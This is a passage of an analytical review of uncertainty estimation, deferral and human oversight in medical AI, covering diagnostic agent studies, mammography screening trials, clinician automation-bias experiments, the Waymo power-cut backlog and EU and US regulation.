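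*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks to a diagnostic agent. The first blocks a diagnosis until the agent has asked about eight standard features of a symptom, such as when it began, where it is and how severe it is. The second has the model produce five lists of possible diagnoses and calculates their semantic entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system adds a warning for another agent, which reviews the diagnosis for safety.

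They tested the system on 150 simulated patients based on exam questions, with one language model playing the patient and another judging the diagnosis.

| System | Features asked about, out of 8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 2.4 | 38.0% |
| Completeness gate only | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Both gates | 6.7 | 49.3% |

The completeness gate made the agent ask more questions, but the diagnoses became slightly worse. They improved only when the second gate was added, and much of that improvement came from the scoring method. The judge marked a case as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere in the system's predictions. With both gates, those predictions came from five lists instead of one, so the system had more chances to be right. Srivastava and colleagues also left the safety reviewer out of the test, so nothing acted on the entropy warnings. The gain of 11.3 points over the basic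 system therefore doesn't show that measuring uncertainty made the diagnoses safer.

The entropy score also has a design flaw. Its formula is

$$H = \frac{1}{\log_2 m}\Big(q_1\log_2\tfrac{1}{q_1} + \dots + q_m\log_2\tfrac{1}{q_m}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of different diagnoses across all five lists, and $q_1$ to $q_m$ are the shares of entries that name each one. Suppose all five lists are identical and each names endocarditis, lymphoma and a drug reaction. The model has been perfectly consistent, but each diagnosis has a share of one third, so $H$ is 1, the maximum. The formula treats a list of several possibilities as disagreement.

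The average score in the test was 0.93. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 85% of the patients must have scored above 0.5. A gate that flags nearly everyone can't help a doctor choose whom to review. Patients who had answered questions about more features had slightly lower entropy, but the correlation was only −0.18, so completeness accounted for about 3% of the variation.

Simulated patients also answer more helpfully than real people do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the language models received the full scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group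 using their usual sources. The participants were not seeking help for their own illnesses, and the models were several generations old. Even so, high confidence based on a complete written case may not carry over to a conversation in which the patient leaves out the most important symptom.

### Replaying the records of real patients

Records from real hospitals include common illnesses, missing results and untidy notes. Wu and Rus (2026) ran the best test of stopping rules on such records in *Safe to Stop?*. They used records from 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each with one of nine diagnoses. The agent started with the patient's history, age, sex and vital signs, and could request any of 12 groups of tests. Each request returned the result in the patient's record or a notice that there was none.

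A separate program estimated the chance that the agent's current diagnosis was wrong. It used the probabilities of the nine diagnoses, the number of missing results, the amount spent so far and other features. The system used that estimate to decide whether to accept the diagnosis, let the agent order its next test or refer the patient to a doctor. The estimate had an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.715 for the probability of the leading diagnosis and 0.552 for the agent's own signal that it was ready to stop.

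The next table compares the two ways of stopping on 367 patients who weren't used for training. Costs are in the study's own units.

| | Agent decides when to stop | Separate program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the agent diagnosed | 100% | 78.8% |
| Wrong diagnoses among them | 30.8% | 16.9% |
| Average number of tests | 1.53 | 0.68 |
| Average cost | 8.14 | 5.57 |

Of every 100 patients, the first system would misdiagnose about 31. The second would misdiagnose about 13 and refer 21 to a doctor. This is a substantial improvement, but about one in six of the second system's diagnoses would still be wrong, and doctors would misdiagnose some of the referred patients too.

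More testing didn't make the agent more accurate. It was wrong about 28.3% of patients when it had only their history and 34.3% after every available test. Results also got slightly worse when the completeness gate gave its agent more information. Both studies used fairly weak models (7 billion and 70 billion parameters), and stronger ones may make better use of extra evidence. But designers can't assume that an uncertain agent will become safer by gathering more information.

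Wu and Rus also wanted a statistical guarantee that at most 25% of the agent's own diagnoses would be wrong and that it would diagnose at least 70% of patients. The second condition stops a system from looking safe by referring almost everyone. For each condition, they calculated how likely the observed result would be if the system were exactly at the limit. For example, an agent that diagnoses 100 patients can make at most 17 errors if the results are to count as evidence, at the usual 5% level, that its error rate is below 25%.

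The researchers acknowledge that they had already looked at the test patients' diagnoses during earlier work, so the results don't count as a guarantee. The system met both targets in only six of the 20 ways they divided the development patients. The error estimate also became less accurate when they masked wording in the notes that related to the diagnosis, which suggests that it had partly relied on what doctors had already written. The overall error limit didn't hold for every group of patients.

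*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) applies a similar design to emergency patients with chest pain. The agent begins with what staff recorded at triage, pays a fixed price for each test and decides when to diagnose. The benchmark reports accuracy, cost and a dangerous-miss rate, which separates errors such as a missed heart attack from harmless ones.

Replays of this kind use real patients but can't show everything that would follow from the agent's choices. If the doctors never ordered a scan, nobody knows what it would have shown. In a real emergency department, the agent's choice of tests would also change how long patients waited and when their treatment began.

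### Sorting chest X-rays

Uncertainty is easier to use when the task is narrower. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for sorting chest X-rays that looks for one condition, fluid in the lungs. An image classifier first estimates the probability of fluid, and a second check measures how much the image differs from a reference set. The system accepts the result immediately only if confidence is high and the image is similar to the reference set.

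Otherwise, it tests the classifier on slightly altered copies of the image, for example with a different contrast, and can accept the result if it is stable. It can also accept a result that at least three of four classifiers agree on. If doubt remains, a general language model suggests an answer and the system passes the image to a person. One version runs these steps in a fixed order, while in the other a language model chooses the next check.

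Li and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 public images, half of them showing fluid in the lungs. The version run by a language model was right 95.3% of the time and the fixed version 93.8%. These figures include the answers suggested for images that were passed to a person. The four classifiers on their own were right 86% to 88% of the time. On the 80% of images with the highest confidence, the language model version was wrong 1.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% to 9.1% for the classifiers.

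This improvement is striking, but it may be too large to be reliable. Four classifiers that are each right 87% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent and ties were broken at random. But networks trained on the same images usually share many mistakes, so other researchers need to repeat the result. Li and colleagues also report that the system could handle 98.9% of images automatically while keeping errors to 5%. Its error rate across all images was already 4.7%, so meeting that target required almost no abstention.

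The even split between healthy and affected patients matters more for a hospital. The reported figures imply that the system correctly clears about 97% of images without fluid. If only 2% of a hospital's X-rays showed fluid, about 63% of the system's positive results would be false alarms at the same rates. The system could also be less accurate on images from a different hospital, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

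### Breast cancer screening

The clinical evidence is much stronger for systems that read mammograms than for any of these agents. An early example is CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023. It adds a deferral rule to an existing AI system that gives each scan a score. The rule accepts the AI's answer at scores where the AI has been more reliable than doctors, and otherwise sends the scan to the doctors. CoDoC learns which scores these are from past cases with both doctors' opinions and confirmed outcomes.

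On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual system of two readers, missed the same number of cancers, and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. This supports comparing the AI's errors with the expert's, as learning to defer requires. But Dvijotham and colleagues calculated these results from old records, so the rule did not affect any woman's care.

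The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists would read a mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the second group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

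Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and required 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. Over two years there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but AI screening met the trial's standard for being no worse than screening by two readers.

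MASAI is good evidence that an AI score can be used to decide how much attention each scan gets, but it isn't evidence for uncertainty estimation. The risk score ranks scans by how likely they are to show cancer, whereas an uncertainty estimate would indicate how likely the AI's assessment is to be wrong. If the AI is nearly sure that a scan shows cancer, the risk is high and the uncertainty is low, and MASAI's rule assigns two readers. If a scan shows an unusual implant that is new to the AI, the AI may give it a low risk score with no good basis, and the scan would then get only one reader.

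The two measures overlap. If a calibrated system gives a scan a 2% probability of cancer and reports "no cancer", its chance of being wrong is also 2%. But MASAI's score from 1 to 10 isn't a probability, and the trial didn't include a separate check for unfamiliar scans. The trial also can't distinguish the effect of assigning readers by risk from the effect of showing radiologists where to look.

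Screening avoids many of the obstacles described at the start of this section. The AI looks for one disease in one type of image, every woman gets the same examination, and cancer records reveal most missed cases within a few years. An agent in an emergency department has none of these advantages.

### Language models in clinics

Language models have also advised clinicians in real clinics. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool that reviewed their notes during each visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any possible mistake was. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. The clinicians still made every diagnosis, and the colours did not show how likely the tool was to be right.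 None of the language-model agents in this section used an uncertainty estimate to decide how a real patient would be diagnosed.

### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial should take place in emergency departments, where common symptoms sometimes have dangerous causes. For the first few months, an agent would assess adults with chest or abdominal pain at perhaps ten hospitals, but staff wouldn't see its output. It would record a list of possible diagnoses and its confidence at fixed times, such as on arrival, after the first results and just before the patient leaves. The researchers would follow up every patient for 30 days, including those sent home without tests, and a panel of doctors who didn't know the agent's answers would decide what each patient had.

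This phase would show whether the agent's confidence was calibrated at each hospital and for each age group, and whether its lists contained the true diagnosis at the stated rate. The researchers would set the thresholds using half the hospitals and test them at the others. They would also report how often the agent's confidence was high when it missed an emergency from a short list chosen in advance.

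In the second phase, a doctor would still see every patient, but senior doctors would have time for a full second assessment of only one patient in five. At the hospitals that hadn't helped set the thresholds, the researchers would randomly assign patients to two groups. In one group, patients would be selected for the second assessment based on the agent's uncertainty. In the other, they would be selected using a simple rule based on age, symptoms and vital signs. The same agent would advise the doctors treating both groups, so any difference between the groups would come from how the second assessments were assigned, not from access to AI.

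The main outcome would be the share of patients whose doctors missed a serious illness at the first visit that was then discovered within 30 days. If doctors missed such an illness in 1% of patients with the simple rule and 0.7% with the uncertainty estimate, the trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group to detect the difference. MASAI had more than 50,000 in each. The researchers would also compare unnecessary tests, waiting times and deaths.

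Uncertainty estimation works for diagnosis if doctors miss fewer serious illnesses when they use the agent's confidence, rather than a simple rule, to choose which patients get a second look. The comparison must use the same amount of senior doctors' time, and the benefit must hold at hospitals that had no part in setting the thresholds. If the simple rule does as well, hospitals might still use the agent for its diagnoses, but they would have no reason to use its confidence to choose patients for a second look.

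## Do clinicians and operators make better decisions when shown uncertainty?

A hospital can use an agent's confidence to choose which patients a senior doctor sees, or show it to the doctor treating the patient. The second use depends on how people respond to the number, which few researchers have tested on clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two such studies. In the best trial since then, physicians did better when shown uncertainty, but the AI's advice was wrong in half the cases. Results elsewhere range from clear gains to no effect and possibly slight harm.

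### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

The main reason to show uncertainty is to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without weighing the evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower on average. Part of the difference may be due to the lack of correct advice rather than to the errors misleading physicians,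 but the trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects.

Experience partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with a false AI finding of an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery).

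| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right and then a wrong suggestion | Scans rated clear, without AI and then with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Long | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The most experienced readers ignored the false aneurysms on brain scans, but even the most experienced mammogram readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The brain scan figures come from only 30 readings per group. Doctors also may not be able to tell from their own confidence when a tool is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool, but their confidence didn't depend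 on whether it was right.

Other clinicians make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists mostly kept their first opinion. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial that randomised groups of clinicians, examined 1,000 red alerts, which a language model raised when it found a possible error in a clinician's notes. Experts rated about 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

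A display that only lowers trust will therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. Let $w$ be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. Suppose a display makes the doctor reject an extra share $g$ of the wrong answers and an extra share $l$ of the right ones. If her own accuracy is $a$ on the first group and $b$ on the second, the share of patients with a correct diagnosis changes by

$$w\,g\,a - (1-w)\,l\,(1-b)$$

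For example, suppose an AI is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone would judge 50% of those 20 correctly and 80% of the other 80. If an uncertainty display makes her reject an extra 10% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, she corrects one mistake and introduces 1.6 new ones on average. If she instead rejects eight wrong answers and two right ones, she corrects four mistakes and introduces 0.4. The display therefore has to help her tell wrong answers from right ones to improve her decisions in this example.

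### Traffic lights and percentages

The trial with the clearest benefit is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All of them assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which physicians were in which group scored this group's reasoning 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

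In the design that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, three models from different companies, including ChatGPT, rate each recommendation. The light is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but under 100%, and green if it is 100%. The rating is partly an outside check, since two of the three models didn't write the advice.

Because one group got both the accuracy figure and the lights, the trial can't separate their effects. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can only make a physician more or less suspicious overall. General suspicion helps when half the advice is wrong. In the example above, rejecting an extra 10% of answers at random lowers the number of correct diagnoses by 0.6 per 100 patients when the AI errs 20% of the time, but raises it by 1.5 when the AI errs half the time. The lights may well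 have directed attention to the planted errors, but confirming this would require a trial with a realistic error rate.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested showing clinicians an AI's confidence percentages without an accuracy figure. Twenty-eight American clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its probability for each class. The AI was right about 81% of the time. When its top probability was below 90%, the clinicians agreed with it less and took about 50% longer than they had with the diagnosis alone. At 90% or above, neither trust nor agreement rose significantly, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase in trust.

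The paper also reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the AI was highly confident, and attributes this to overreliance. This result is doubtful, because the same table lists a drop of 8.7 points at low confidence as statistically insignificant. The two results imply margins of error that differ about thirtyfold, while the margins for trust are nearly equal, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Every clinician also saw the stages in the same order, and the AI was probably less confident on harder images. The extra time may therefore be due to the image as much as the percentage.

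Uncertainty scores also don't help people catch errors that the AI makes confidently. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged an AI's labels for images of blood cells, each shown with an uncertainty score. They agreed with 12 of 30 wrong labels. The test deliberately included wrong labels with low uncertainty, so some of those agreements were a reasonable response to a misleading score.

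Even an accurate warning may not improve the decision if the doctor can't do better than the AI on that case. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which decisions didn't improve because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Learning to defer takes into account how well the person would do alone.

Two experiments outside medicine found weak effects or none. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI partners. The AI's confidence had little effect on whether they switched answers, though the quality of its explanation had a considerable effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78,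 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale. They were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they noticed its certainty, but explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence.

Larger gains in the literature often come from comparing AI assistance with no AI. HealthExec reports on an experiment in which 302 physicians from 41 countries diagnosed skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% without AI to 77.0% when they saw an AI's probabilities. Seeing the AI's diagnosis without the probabilities could have raised accuracy just as much.

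Labels can also change how long a doctor spends on a scan. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Scans tagged as normal are probably easier to read, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. The system is meant to save time on these scans, but a cancer wrongly tagged as normal would also get less attention.

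### Lists of possible diagnoses

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial that compared conformal sets, which are longer for unclear cases, with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. The tasks were general, and the participants weren't doctors making diagnoses.

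Radiologists shown fixed-length lists from GPT-4 did no better than those without AI. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan.

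| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (95% interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for any | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

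Doctors often write lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but here the list seems to have had the opposite effect. When the first of the five diagnoses was wrong, most radiologists still gave it as their answer. The formats also differed in which cases the model got wrong, so some errors may have been more believable than others. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this restriction also removed the cases where the advice could differ most.

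These lists always had five entries and no probabilities, so a radiologist couldn't see how confident the model was. Conformal sets would show this, but nobody has tested them in a comparable trial with doctors. The best way for a person to use a set is also not fully defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A doctor could pick the diagnosis she favours from the set, treat the set as a warning and examine the patient again, or add a disease that she thinks the AI has missed. These choices give different error rates, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to any of them.

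### Doubt expressed in words

A chatbot or agent can express doubt in words, such as "this may be endocarditis". *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports an earlier finding that such hedges lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but didn't make them more accurate. The formula predicts this result when hedges make people less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong.

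Hedges can help only if models use them when their answers are likely to be wrong, and models often don't. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested whether three language models, including Gemini 3, would treat invented drug names as real medicines. Of the answers that treated an invented name as real, between 66% and 98% expressed no doubt, depending on the model and type of name. A nurse who looked up a misspelled prescription could get a fluent description of a drug that doesn't exist.

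*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews similar evidence. In a 2023 study, models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. A 2025 study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a patient may most need to know how uncertain the advice is.

Clinicians and operators also have to understand which kind of uncertainty they are being shown. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* notes that most clinical systems combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into one score, so a doctor may mistake a gap in the model's training data for an illness that is hard to diagnose. The paper also cites studies in which clinicians misread or ignored uncertainty displays.

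### How many cases people can take

When an agent defers, someone has to be free to take the case. An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day and defers 10% sends 100 to people. At ten minutes each, those cases take nearly 17 hours, or about two doctors' full shifts. If cases became uncertain independently, the daily number of deferrals would be between about 80 and 120 on 95% of days, and a hospital could plan for it.

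But many cases can become uncertain for the same reason. Suppose the 1,000 cases arrive evenly over eight hours, so that 12.5 an hour need a doctor, and three doctors can together review 18 an hour. Then a laboratory changes its equipment, and the agent defers 40% of its cases because the results look unfamiliar. Fifty an hour now need a doctor, so the queue grows by 32 an hour. After two hours, 64 patients are waiting, and the next to join will wait more than three and a half hours. Even if engineers fix the problem then, the doctors will need almost 12 hours to clear the queue, because they can review only 5.5 more cases an hour than arrive.

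Deferral formulas usually treat the burden of asking a person as fixed. In this example, the burden grows with every patient in the queue, so a threshold that was right in the morning no longer works two hours later. Raising the threshold isn't a good solution, because the agent's doubts may be justified. The hospital can send one alert about the shared cause instead of hundreds of requests, and doctors can first see the patients whom waiting would harm most.

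### The San Francisco power cut

Requests for human confirmation delayed some of Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

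Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

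The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is probably a count of stops, because only 829 cars were in the area.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, two months after the power cut, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which works only while few cars need help at once. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests for help during the power cut. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often remote workers step in. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how large a surge in requests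 the system could handle.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Each request could be sensible on its own, but managers set staffing levels on the assumption that the requests wouldn't all come at once. Stopping to ask can also cause harm, because a stationary car can block an ambulance and a patient can get sicker while their case waits for review.

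Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can now also mark a region as having a power cut, so that the cars there treat dark lights as part of the outage and send fewer requests. This addresses the shared cause directly, but it also removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark intersections without them.

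### Binding rules and guidance

Neither European nor American rules contain a general requirement to show a confidence figure for each patient. The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classifies AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for such a system to state its accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand those limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Displaying uncertainty can help meet these duties, but the Act doesn't prescribe it. The Act set August 2027 as the date these duties would apply to medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to a year.

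In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 governs decision-support software. Under the Act, some of this software doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that does count as a device, and can set binding conditions for particular types of device.

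FDA guidance is advisory, so companies may comply in other ways. The agency's 2022 guidance on decision-support software warns of automation bias and advises developers to tell users about missing or unexpected patient data. The agency revised this guidance in January 2026. Separate draft guidance from January 2025, on devices that use AI, recommends that labels describe the device's performance and limitations. Most of this advice concerns how a device performs across many patients rather than for the individual patient a doctor has to make a decision about.

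In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly proposes that hospitals buying an AI system get testable promises from the supplier about calibration, performance in different groups of patients, and how uncertainty changes when the system meets unfamiliar cases. If calibration error later rose significantly above its level at deployment, the hospital could restrict or suspend the system. These promises cover the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so hospitals would need another to cover whether doctors make better decisions when shown them.

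### Evidence still needed

A convincing study would give every doctor the same AI advice, with errors at the rate found in practice, and randomly assign the doctors to three groups. The first group would see only the advice. The second would also see a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, equally prominent for every case. The third would see the advice with the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, after researchers had checked its calibration at that hospital. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of useful information about each case from the effect of general suspicion, which the traffic-light trial couldn't do.

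The study should measure what doctors do, because their statements about trust can be misleading. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on sore throats in which greater agreement with the AI went with lower stated trust. The main results would be the share of wrong AI answers that doctors reject, the share of right ones they accept, the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the time per patient. If doctors correct 50% of the AI's errors with the general warning and 60% with the confidence display, detecting the difference takes about 390 errors in each group. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, that is about 3,900 cases per group, and more if some doctors are much better than others at spotting errors. The study should run for months, since a display that people notice in a 75-minute session may go unnoticed by the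 tenth week.

Surges in uncertain cases need a separate test, which could be run in a simulator. On randomly chosen shifts, a shared fault would make four times as many cases uncertain as usual. Researchers would record how long urgent cases waited and how many errors doctors still caught as the queue grew.

Showing uncertainty is worthwhile if doctors who see the confidence display diagnose more cases correctly than those who see the general warning, and if staff can keep urgent cases moving during a surge. If the general warning works as well, hospitals could hide the number from doctors and use it only to choose which cases get a second reader.
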